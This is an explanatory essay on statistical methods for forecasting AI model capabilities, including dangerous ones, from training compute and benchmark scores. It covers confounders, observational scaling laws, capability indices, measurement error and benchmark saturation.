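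Researchers can control for an effect of the outcome through their choice of data, without adding a variable to the regression. The average height of men in Britain and the United States appeared to fall during the nineteenth century, although living standards and childhood nutrition were improving. One explanation that Cinelli and colleagues discuss is that many of the records come from soldiers, and taller men may have been less likely to enlist because they had better civilian jobs. A study limited to AI models whose developers had reported a dangerous capability would have the same weakness.

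A variable from before training can also be a bad control. Suppose access to capital and security expertise both help a developer win a government contract. Capital also determines the developer's compute, and expertise also determines its models' attack skill, but the contract itself affects neither compute nor attack skill. Among developers with a contract, those with less capital tend to have more expertise, so adding the contract, a collider, to the regression creates a negative link between compute and attack skill.

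### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list a regression's coefficients in Table 2, with the main exposure and the control variables in the same format. Readers tend to interpret all the coefficients in the same way, a mistake that Westreich and Greenland named the Table 2 fallacy.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. Age and smoking may affect both HIV and stroke, so the researchers control for them, and age also affects smoking. If the diagram is complete, the coefficient for HIV is a total effect. The coefficient for smoking is only a direct effect, because the regression holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any harm that smoking does by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient for age leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

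Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and stroke. Only the HIV coefficient remains a sound estimate of an effect, because the factor is linked to HIV only through smoking, which is already in the regression. The smoking coefficient is now confounded. The age coefficient is also wrong, because age and the unmeasured factor both affect smoking, so holding smoking fixed links them.

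Readers could misread a table of predictors for AI models in the same way. In the recipe example, the table would list 2 for the score and −1 for compute, and a reader might conclude that compute makes models safer. The coefficient for parameters could be even more confusing. Two models with the same compute and different numbers of parameters must also differ in training tokens, so in a regression that includes compute, this coefficient describes the effect of a larger model trained on less data. It is little help in predicting what happens when a developer enlarges a model and keeps the data the same.

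This kind of confusion is common in other fields. *Prediction or causality?*, a review of 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields, found that 46 of them (26%) mixed up prediction and causation. The most common mistake was interpreting predictors as causes in prediction studies, and choosing controls for their ability to predict the outcome in causal studies, which can easily bring in mediators. Experimental studies have similar problems. In a survey by Montgomery and colleagues (2018), cited in *Statistical Rethinking*, only 52% of 75 experimental articles in three political science journals avoided controlling for, or selecting on, something that the treatment could have changed.

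Westreich and Greenland suggest that researchers report only the coefficient for the main exposure and mention the controls in a footnote. To report several effects, researchers can fit a separate regression for each one, or state whether each coefficient is a total or a direct effect. For AI models, they would fit one regression for the effect of compute and another, labelled as a forecast, that includes the benchmark scores.

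### Why forecasters can use mediators anyway

People who build predictive models can reasonably reply that they were not trying to estimate an effect. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that a predictive modeller doesn't need to work out the causal role of each variable. A predictor should have a strong association with the outcome and good data behind it, and it must be available when the forecast is made. The barrel in which a wine ages may help explain the wine's quality, but it can't be used to predict that quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Benchmark scores are likewise excellent predictors for a finished model, but they aren't available for one that a developer is still planning.

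Shmueli also shows that a regression that is wrong about causes can forecast better than a correct one. The expected error of a forecast has three parts: the unpredictable variation in the outcome, the squared bias from using the wrong formula, and the variance from estimating the formula on limited data. Someone who wants an explanation tries to remove the bias, but a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may do better by dropping a real cause if there are too few cases to estimate its coefficient well. This matters for AI, where a data set may contain only a few dozen comparable models.

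In *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, McElreath concludes from a simulation that "prediction and causal inference are just not the same task." Half of the 1,000 simulated plants get a treatment that reduces fungus, but neither the treatment nor the fungus affects growth. An unmeasured factor, such as moisture, increases both fungus and growth. A regression that includes fungus makes both the treatment and the fungus appear to help plants grow. Yet its errors are smaller, with a standard deviation of 2.11 compared with 2.21 when fungus is left out, and McElreath notes that it would also predict the growth of new plants better.

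The right regression therefore depends on the decision it informs. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”*, distinguish the people an intervention should reach from the causes it should change. A prediction can identify the people even if it relies on easily measured proxies for the causes. Similarly, an evaluator with limited staff could use 2S − C to decide which models to examine first, which would correctly put Model 3 ahead of Model 2. A regulator considering a cap on compute would need the total effect instead.

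### When the weights stop working

The weights can be used for prediction without settling causal questions, but they describe a particular population of models, so they stay accurate only while developers, recipes and the selection of models remain similar. In the example, the weight of −1 works because every part of a score that compute does not explain comes from a recipe that also adds attack skill.

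Suppose a new training method raises the general ability of every model by one unit and adds no attack skill beyond what that ability brings. In the formula 2S − C, the whole gain would count as a better recipe of the old kind, so the formula would overestimate the danger of every new model by one unit. Its mean squared error would rise from 0 to 1. The error of the forecast from the score alone, 1.5 × S, would rise only from 0.5 to 0.75, making it the more accurate of the two. Training aimed at the benchmarks themselves could cause a similar failure.

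A change in which models enter the data can cause the same problem. Suppose developers release only models that score 0 or more, so that Model 4 never appears. Among the other three, the high-compute models have an average capability of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the low-compute model also has a capability of 1. A regression on compute alone would then give compute a weight of zero, although the right weight for models in general is +1. A forecaster who used the zero weight for a model still in training, which might turn out like Model 4, would ignore useful evidence.

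In practice, training recipes change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists post-training, data selection and the passage of time as reasons why pre-training compute is an uncertain guide to a finished model's performance. König and colleagues describe time as a confounder. Newer model families need less compute to reach a given score, which might be due to better architectures, but their training data has changed over the same years. They also note that nobody can verify from observational data alone that all confounders have been controlled for. Verifying this requires experiments or outside knowledge of how developers make their choices.

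Effects can also differ between model families. König and colleagues cite evidence that scaling-law coefficients change with the composition of the training data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier method for overlooking systematic differences between families, and proposes a model that allows for them. Pooling many families gives a more precise average, but that average may be wrong for the family a forecaster cares about. Estimating separate coefficients for each family would avoid this, but needs more models per family than most developers have released.

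## How much of what compute tells us is already in the benchmark scores?

A benchmark score reflects both how much compute a developer used and how well the developer used it. This gives scores an advantage over compute when a forecast covers models from many developers. It also means that a forecaster with enough scores might be able to ignore compute, because compute's effect on a model already appears in the model's results. Researchers have built forecasts on that assumption since 2024. Their data are good evidence that compute and scores carry much of the same information, but they only weakly support the claim that compute adds no further information.

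### Forecasts from compute alone

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) provides the usual baseline. Owen fitted an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, so that a model trained with C FLOP has a predicted score of

σ(β log C + α)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This shape suits benchmark scores, which start near the level of guessing, rise, and flatten out near 100%. According to Kearns, Owen found that this curve predicted scores more accurately than the alternatives, and corrected it for the marks a model would get by guessing.

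Owen's curves pool models from different developers, and some developers get much more ability from the same compute than others. The models below come from a table in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
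| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 69.8% |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 69.6% |
| Llama-30B | 32.5 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 58.5% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 57.9% |

Falcon-180B took 4.5 times the compute of Llama-2-70B to reach the same score, and Phi-2 nearly matched Llama-30B with a twelfth of the compute. Part of Phi-2's advantage arises because its training data included text written by another model, and its compute figure leaves out the compute used to write that text. Even so, a curve that uses only compute will wrongly place Falcon-180B well above Llama-2-70B and Phi-2 well below Llama-30B on this exam.

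### The three equations of observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who wrote that 2024 paper, proposed a way around the problem. An observational scaling law is a curve fitted across existing models that predicts one ability from a few capability measures extracted from other benchmarks. It costs little, because nobody has to train a new series of models to fit it. The method has three equations, written here for success rates:

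- S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f
- B_i ≈ γ_i · S
- log-odds of Y ≈ β · S + α

S is a short list of numbers that describes a model's capabilities. In the first equation, each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and each model family f has its own slope θ and intercept ν. In the second, the model's score B_i on benchmark i is a weighted sum of the capabilities. The third predicts Y, the success rate on some harder or newer task, from the same capabilities. It uses log-odds to keep the predicted rate between 0 and 1.

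Consider a made-up example with a single capability, S, and compute C measured in FLOP. In family A, S = log₁₀ C − 21. Family B is ten times less efficient, so S = log₁₀ C − 22. The log-odds of success on a new task are 2S − 4 in both families. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a model from family A has S = 3 and succeeds 88% of the time, while a model from family B has S = 2 and succeeds 50% of the time. A forecaster who knows only the compute must give both models the same forecast, but one who works out S from the benchmark scores gets both right without knowing the compute or the family.

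The last step works because compute and family are missing from the third equation. A more general version would be

log-odds of Y ≈ β · S + α + δ log C + λ_f

where δ is any extra effect of compute and λ_f any extra advantage of a family. The 2024 method sets both to zero. In the terms of the causal diagram, it assumes that capabilities screen off compute and everything else about how a developer made the model. The earlier example of a training recipe that adds attack skill beyond general ability breaks this assumption, and there δ was −1.

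The assumption is more plausible when the forecast uses several capabilities. If a developer adds a lot of code to the training data, the model's programming score will rise, and the forecast can use that higher score. But this works only for skills that the benchmarks cover. Ruan and colleagues' forecast of how well models would transcribe words into the phonetic alphabet missed the exact trend, and they suggest that their benchmarks may not have covered the skill well.

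### The evidence for each equation

To test the second equation, Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models (models before any fine-tuning) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

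The figure is so high partly because the models vary so widely. The smallest took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train and the largest 6.3 × 10²⁴, nearly 50,000 times as much. In a group that mixes toy models with the best open models of the time, the strong ones beat the weak ones at almost everything. In a sample of models of similar strength, the later components would probably explain more of the variation.

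A component can also matter more for a particular forecast than its share of the variance suggests. In Ruan and colleagues' fitted formula for three-digit subtraction, the third component's coefficient is more than six times the first's. The third component varies less between models, so this ratio overstates its importance, but a forecaster who kept only the first, general component would lose a useful predictor.

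The first equation also fit the data well. Within each family that used a consistent recipe, the general component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² (the share of variance the fitted line accounts for) above 0.9. Many of these lines are fitted to only a few models, though. Llama 2 has only three sizes, and a straight line will usually fit three rising points well.

For the third equation, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and forecast the other 30. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had described as abilities that appear suddenly in large models. Forecasts from the three components were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. To check whether this depended on the split, they repeated the comparison on four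 such tasks, dividing the models either by compute or by accuracy and varying the test set from 60% of the models down to 5%. Forecasts from the components were much more accurate overall in seven of the eight comparisons.

They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas again predicted performance better than compute did, although forecasts of grade-school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off. This is stronger evidence than a test on existing models, because the researchers could not have adjusted the formulas to fit the results.

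Compute did give reasonable forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes noise. Its forecasts were still inaccurate for the Phi models, whose performance the component scores predicted well.

The same method used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. The formula for one agent benchmark, AgentBench, is a weighted sum of seven benchmark scores plus a constant, with the largest weights on programming and general knowledge. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so the forecast had to use scores, and nobody could compare it with a forecast based on compute. The test was also small, with only GPT-4 and Claude 2 held back on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

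### Beating compute does not make it redundant

These comparisons test scores against compute, so they don't show how much adding compute would improve a forecast that already uses the scores. Ruan and colleagues report no forecast that uses both. In both of the earlier invented examples, the score predicted better than compute did, but adding compute to the score made no difference among the 1,000 models and removed all the remaining error in the training-recipe example.

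The comparison also somewhat favored the benchmark scores, because they already reflected each family's efficiency, while the curve based on compute had to treat all families alike. Compute would predict better with a separate line for each family, but a forecaster could then use it for a new family only after several of its models had been tested. Even within a family, compute is not a very dependable predictor. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasts from compute within one family typically need at least five models. They tried the Qwen1.5 family on one pair of tasks and the OPT family on another, and in each case the forecast was accurate for one task and inaccurate for the other.

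The tight fit within families makes it hard to tell whether compute adds anything there. If the general component accounts for 90% of the variance in log compute, only the remaining 10% can be used to estimate a separate effect of compute. The standard error of the compute coefficient is then about three times what it would be if compute and the general component were unrelated. With three to five models, almost any value of the coefficient would be compatible with the data.

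Among models with similar scores, compute varies much more across families, as Falcon-180B and Llama-2-70B show. But when two models have equal scores, the one with more compute is the one whose developer used compute less efficiently. That difference may help predict a dangerous capability, as it did in the training-recipe example, or it may not help at all, if the extra compute was wasted. The variation in compute that scores don't explain therefore limits what compute could add to a forecast, and finding out how much of that variation is useful requires a forecast that uses both.

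One of the paper's own measures can lead to double counting. To make their charts easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted each model's capabilities into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. This "equivalent" compute is expressed in FLOP but comes entirely from benchmark scores. Falcon-180B's real training compute was 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but on MMLU alone its equivalent would be about 8.4 × 10²³, the training compute of Llama-2-70B. A forecaster who adds the equivalent figure to the scores counts the scores twice. The ratio between real and equivalent compute does add information, because it measures efficiency, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

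### Is general ability a stand-in for scale?

If the general component only measured a model's size, compute and scores would carry the same information, and choosing between them would hardly matter. Psychologists have studied a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a general factor of intelligence. AI models show the same pattern, but unlike people, they have a known size that affects nearly all their results.

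Two studies, both summarised by Kearns, applied the psychologists' methods to language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models with 410 million to 530 billion parameters. The average correlation between scores on any two tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, the largest of which, "comprehension", had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. The statistical fit was poor by the usual standards, as they expected with so few models.

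Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. They tried to match the tests to a standard theory of human abilities, with separate factors for reasoning, knowledge and so on, but could not get an acceptable fit. Their final model had two factors. One of these, which they called "artificial general ability", affected every test and accounted for 66% of the variance. Parameter count explained a quarter of the variation in this factor, and data, methods and training time could account for much of the rest.

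Kearns then used a much larger sample of 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard, with scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two subtasks was 0.64. Kearns next fitted a curve like Owen's to each subtask, using parameter count instead of compute, and subtracted the curve's predictions from the scores. The average correlation between the remainders was lower, at 0.48.

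Size therefore accounts for part of the agreement between subtasks, but most of it remains. By a rough calculation, if size were the only thing two subtasks had in common and affected both equally, it would have to explain 64% of the variance in each to produce a correlation of 0.64. In Kearns's data it explained between 12% and 52%. If the typical figure is around 30%, removing size should lower the correlation to about 0.49, which is close to what Kearns found.

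But removing the effect of parameter count doesn't remove the effect of compute. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are nearly the same size, but Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, which took almost nine times the compute. It scored 66% on MMLU, compared with 44% for the older model. Some of the correlation of 0.48 may come from such differences. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac had discarded most of theirs as redundant.

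Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is largely an illusion produced by size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. In Kearns's own model, which includes size and converts the scores to log-odds, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the shares were almost the same (41% and 37%), so the conversion, rather than size, split up the general factor. The new factors still rise with size, and among the three largest, the R² with parameter count ranges from 0.38 to 0.55, about the same as for the single factor they replaced (0.47).

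These results suggest that general ability and model size overlap substantially but are not the same. Parameter count explains between a quarter and a half of the variation in the main factor, depending on the study. Compute would probably explain more, because it also reflects how long developers trained a model, but none of the three studies used it in this calculation.

### Predicting a subtask from the others

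Kearns also tested forecasts by withholding one subtask at a time and estimating each model's capabilities from the rest. Kearns then fitted a line between those capabilities and the withheld scores for the 80% of models that did worst, and used it to predict the scores of the best 20%. The test compared Kearns's model, in which size helps to determine a model's capabilities, with a method that used principal components of the scores, as in an observational scaling law, and one that used size alone. The table gives the mean squared error, measured in log-odds, along with averages that leave out one unusually hard subtask, a puzzle about what a person was doing at different times of day.

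| Method | Information used | Average error | Without the hardest subtask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kearns's model | Other scores and size | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | Other scores | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | Parameter count | 3.561 | 2.35 |

Size alone did worst on all 19 subtasks, as expected, because a single score is noisy and a small model with good data can beat a large one. Comparing the first two methods is a more direct test of whether an input adds anything to the scores, because only one of them uses size. Kearns's model had the smaller average error overall and smaller errors on 12 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Pairing the errors on each subtask gives a more sensitive test, but the p-value is still about 0.18, and 70% of the gap between the two averages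 comes from the one hard subtask.

Even if Kearns's model had clearly won, that would not have shown that including size was the reason. The model also gives each subtask its own error term, so that an oddly worded set of instructions, for example, need not distort the estimate of general ability. Principal components have no such term, so every quirk of a benchmark counts as part of the AI models' capabilities. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing two versions of Kearns's model, one with size and one without. Kearns made that comparison only for how well each version described the data. Including size improved the results on measures that penalise complexity and slightly worsened them on the others.

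### Indices that include size and indices that don't

A forecaster who uses a published capability index needs to know what went into it. Kearns's model uses size as evidence of capability, so two AI models with identical scores can get different estimates if one is larger. This is reasonable, but a forecaster who then adds size as a separate predictor alongside those estimates counts it twice.

Suppose a model's size suggests a capability of 2, its scores suggest 4, and the two estimates are equally reliable. An index that uses both will give 3. If a forecaster then adjusts for the model's small size by combining the index with the size-based estimate as if they were independent, the index will get twice the weight of that estimate, and the result will be about 2.7. Size then has two-thirds of the total weight instead of half.

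Fitting one regression with both the index and size as predictors would prevent this error. In this example, the size coefficient would be zero, but only because the index already includes all the predictive information in size.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does not have this problem, because it is calculated from scores alone. Its formula resembles CAISI's, but it uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks and gives each benchmark a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the first fit, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and no data on compute or release dates. By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

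Epoch AI adjusts the benchmark scores before fitting the index. It rescales them so that the score a model would get by guessing becomes zero and the highest achievable score, which faulty questions can lower, becomes 100%. For example, about 43% of the problems in one part of the original FrontierMath benchmark had errors, so a raw score of 40% there counts as roughly 70%. If a model has several scores on the same benchmark under different settings, Epoch AI uses the highest.

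Compute played no part in building the index, so a relationship between the two is a real finding. The researchers estimated it within three families of Meta's Llama models. Ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on average, and by 0.28 to 0.46 units depending on the family. They also estimated that better methods would raise the capability of the leading models by about 0.3 units a year with no increase in compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimates, a year of better methods raises capability as much as using six times the compute. Equal compute is therefore weak evidence that two models released a few years apart are equally capable, while the index measures the combined result of compute and methods.

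The index leaves out compute, but it can still count overlapping evidence twice. Every benchmark contributes to it, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double that benchmark's influence. Epoch AI avoids one case of this by using only the newer version of FrontierMath when a model has taken both. A forecaster can also count a score twice by adding it to an index that already contains it. The index now includes two security benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, as well as METR's time horizons. Someone who raises a forecast of cyberattack skill because of a high index score, and again because of a high Cybench score, has counted part of the Cybench result twice.

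This also affects how well the index seems to predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* related capability to the logarithm of the time horizon in about 60% of the models that had both, then checked the result on the rest and found an R² of 0.85. Repeating that check with the current index would overstate how well it predicts, because the index now includes time horizons.

### Two tests of the same benchmarks

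An index with one number per model may also lose information that separate benchmark scores would keep. If so, compute could appear to improve on the index only because it is related to that lost information. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot to test how much information is lost by using a single number.

Zhu mainly asked whether the four "economic" benchmarks measure something different from the other eight. The economic ones imitate paid work, such as professional tasks, banking procedures and command-line jobs. The others cover science, coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before looking at the data, and reported the two that failed.

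In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu first removed the part of each score that release date could predict, then counted the factors that explained more variance than factors from random data of the same size. Only one did, so the economic benchmarks failed the test. Zhu's plan therefore did not allow a separate economic factor, although one appeared in an exploratory analysis that forced the data into three factors.

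The predictive test measured whether several factors forecast an economic benchmark better than a single average does. Zhu withheld each economic benchmark in turn, computed factors from the other eleven, and predicted the withheld scores of models not used in the fitting. The average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The economic benchmarks therefore passed this test, although they failed the structural one.

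Both results can be right, because a real second factor can be too small to stand out from chance and still improve a forecast. With only 96 configurations, even random data produce fairly large factors. The gain was not specific to economic benchmarks, since three factors also predicted seven of the other eight better than the average did. The gain is probably real, but it is small and depends on the method. It appeared with simple linear methods and reversed with decision trees, which fitted the data less well to begin with.

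Zhu also found that release date now has much the same relationship to the general factor as size had in earlier studies. Date accounted for half of the factor's variation. Removing it lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval around this 14.9-point drop includes zero. Zhu had required a drop of at least 15 points, based on the belief that removing size had cut the share in Kearns's data from 72% to 41%. Zhu later acknowledged that this reading was mistaken but did not change the threshold. In the 58 cases with training compute data, removing compute as well as date did not reduce the share any further. Newer models tend to use more compute, so the two variables are hard to separate.

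The part of the study most relevant to double counting is a series of forecasts, each using different information. All errors below are for economic benchmarks, are measured in standard deviations, and come from models left out of the fitting.

| Information used | Typical error | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release timing and scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
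| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 80% |

Timing and scale alone explain nearly half the variance. But once the three factors are included, adding facts about the model makes the forecast very slightly worse. These additions did reduce the error on the models used for fitting, from 0.410 to 0.391, which suggests that the extra variables picked up chance patterns. In a separate analysis of one economic benchmark, parameter count contributed little once the factors were included, while whether the model was using its reasoning mode mattered more.

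Screening off would produce this pattern, and the result is better evidence than a direct comparison of scores and compute as predictors. It is still a weak test of compute, because most developers of the leading models do not publish parameter counts. The measure of scale was therefore missing for much of the sample, and a variable with so many gaps has little chance of improving a forecast. Zhu had actual compute figures for 58 models, but used them only to check the correction for release date.

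## When does compute still improve a forecast after the scores are known?

Compute can still improve a forecast when benchmark scores are noisy or missing, even if it affects a dangerous capability only through general ability, because it indicates what ability to expect from a model of that scale. Compute may also indicate how much a model could still improve, which a test of the current version doesn't measure.

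### The weight that compute deserves

The earlier example of an unmeasured recipe let the score measure ability perfectly. Now suppose that the score contains some error. With C for compute, as before, and U for the quality of the recipe:

capability = C + U

score = capability + error

Assume that C, U and the error are independent and follow bell curves. The forecaster then has two estimates of capability. Compute suggests a capability of C, which is wrong by U, and the score is wrong by the measurement error. The best combination gives more weight to whichever estimate is usually closer to the truth:

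weight on compute = var(error) / (var(error) + var(U))

Here var means variance, and the score gets the rest of the weight. If all the variances are 1, compute and the score each get half the weight, and the error variance of the forecast is 0.50. With the score alone, the best forecast is two-thirds of the score, and the error variance is 0.67. Adding compute therefore reduces the error variance by 25%.

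For a model with C = 1 and a score of 1, a regression on compute alone predicts a capability of 1. A regression on the score alone predicts 0.67, because a forecaster who knows only that the score is above average should attribute part of it to luck. Adding the two predictions gives 1.67, but the joint estimate is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The score equals the prediction from compute, so the forecaster has no reason to suspect good or bad luck.

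In the earlier example of 1,000 models, marking down a small model with a high score was a mistake, because compute added no information once the score was known. When the score is noisy, marking the model down somewhat is correct. For a model with C = −1 and a score of 1, the joint estimate is 0, compared with 0.67 from the score alone. Adding the two separate predictions gives −0.33, which is too low.

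A forecaster can estimate the weight from data. Scores scatter around the compute trend because recipes differ and tests are noisy, so the formula's denominator is the variance of that scatter. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has one of 5, compute should get a weight of 5²/10² = 25%. Errors this large do occur. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that different testing software can move a model's score by more than 5 points, while repeated runs of the same test differ by 1 to 3. A forecaster who measured the error only by rerunning the test might put it at 3 points and give compute a weight of 9%, which would be too low.

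Compute can have a large weight and still improve the forecast only slightly. In this example, adding compute removes a share of the error variance equal to its weight times the share of the variance in capability that it accounts for. With all variances at 1, that is ½ × ½, or 25%. Among leading models with similar amounts of compute, the variance of C might be only 0.1. Compute would still get half the weight, but adding it would remove less than 5% of the error variance because it hardly differs between models. Within a model family, the recipe hardly varies. If the variance of U is 0.1 and the others are 1, adding compute removes 83% of the error variance.

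These figures assume the forecaster knows the compute exactly. If the compute estimate has an error variance of 1, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the benefit falls from 25% to 10%.

### Averaging over more benchmarks

Averaging ten benchmarks with independent errors would cut the error variance of the score from 1 to 0.1. Compute would then get only about a tenth of the weight, and its benefit would shrink to about 5%. The table keeps the variances of C and U at 1.

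| Score used | Variance of its error | Weight on compute | Forecast error, score alone | Forecast error, both | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One very noisy benchmark | 9 | 0.90 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 45% |
| One ordinary benchmark | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Ten benchmarks, half of the error shared | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 18% |
| Ten benchmarks, independent errors | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 5% |

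The third row is there because real benchmarks often share errors. For example, several of them may use the same language model to grade answers. Adding questions averages out the quirks of individual questions, but not the grader's biases towards particular models. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), two graders with 30 questions gave more reliable results than one grader could with any number of questions on three of the four benchmarks studied. A forecaster who treats ten benchmarks with shared errors as independent will trust their average too much and give compute too little weight.

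These results are consistent with Zhu's finding that facts about a model did not improve a forecast based on eleven other benchmarks. With that many scores, even a perfectly measured input might have added only a few per cent, which would be hard to detect.

### Why a significant compute coefficient proves little

A positive compute coefficient doesn't prove that compute makes models dangerous in some way that bypasses general ability. In the example above, compute has no such path, and its coefficient is still 0.5. Psychologists have the same problem when they claim that a new questionnaire predicts something beyond what existing ones do. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how often noisy measurements make such claims look true.

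In a simulation of 120 summer days, heat raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt left a correlation of 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that only 40% of their variance reflected the temperature. In 10,000 repetitions, this spurious correlation was statistically significant 92% of the time.

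In a forecast, the benchmark score corresponds to the heat ratings and compute to ice cream sales. Compute causes ability, whereas ice cream doesn't cause heat, but in both cases controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the link with the outcome.

Collecting more data makes the false conclusion more likely, because it gives a more precise estimate of a coefficient that does not measure a direct effect. Suppose the dangerous capability equals general ability plus other causes with a variance of 1, and all the other variances are also 1. A regression on about 80 models would then find a significant compute coefficient roughly four times in five, although compute has no direct effect. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the false-positive rate typically peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the score in this example has a reliability of 0.67. Near-perfect measures remove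 the spurious link, and if all the measures are very poor, the regression detects almost nothing.

They recommend a structural equation model, which estimates the measurement error along with the relationships between the underlying variables. If only one measure is available, researchers can assume a range of reliabilities and check whether their conclusion holds. In the example, correcting for the true error variance of 1 reduces the compute coefficient to zero. If the researcher assumes an error variance of only 0.6, the coefficient falls to 0.29, and a false effect of compute remains.

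This remedy needs a lot of data. Westfall and Yarkoni found that when the predictor and the control were strongly related, a study needed about 200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real partial correlation of 0.2, even if the control was measured perfectly. It needed about 400 cases if the control's reliability was 0.8, and about 2,300 if it was 0.4. Few data sets of comparable AI models with known compute are close to that large.

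A forecaster, however, should keep the uncorrected coefficient if the next model's score will be about as noisy as the old ones. The correction is meant for questions about causes, and using it in a forecast would mean treating a noisy score as exact.

A coefficient of zero is no easier to interpret. In the earlier example, a good recipe added attack skill beyond general ability, so the dangerous capability was C + 2U, and the compute coefficient was −1 with a perfect score. If the score has an error variance of 1, the coefficient rises to zero and compute adds nothing to the forecast. With an error variance of 0.1, the coefficient is −0.82, and adding compute reduces the variance of the forecast error from 0.71 to 0.36. More accurate tests can therefore make compute more useful when it helps to estimate how good the recipe is, but they make it less useful when it only corrects for noise.

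### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together near its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), a question provides the most information when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. In CAISI's formula, the information from a task is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time, so an evaluator would need about 13 of the easier tasks to learn as much as from one of the harder ones.

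*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind in a related statistical model of test results. The estimated information was close to zero for a large share of questions, especially for the weakest and strongest AI models. Part of the collapse came from treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact, and averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty largely avoided it.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) assessed saturation in 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores, and rated saturation high or very high on 29 benchmarks. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

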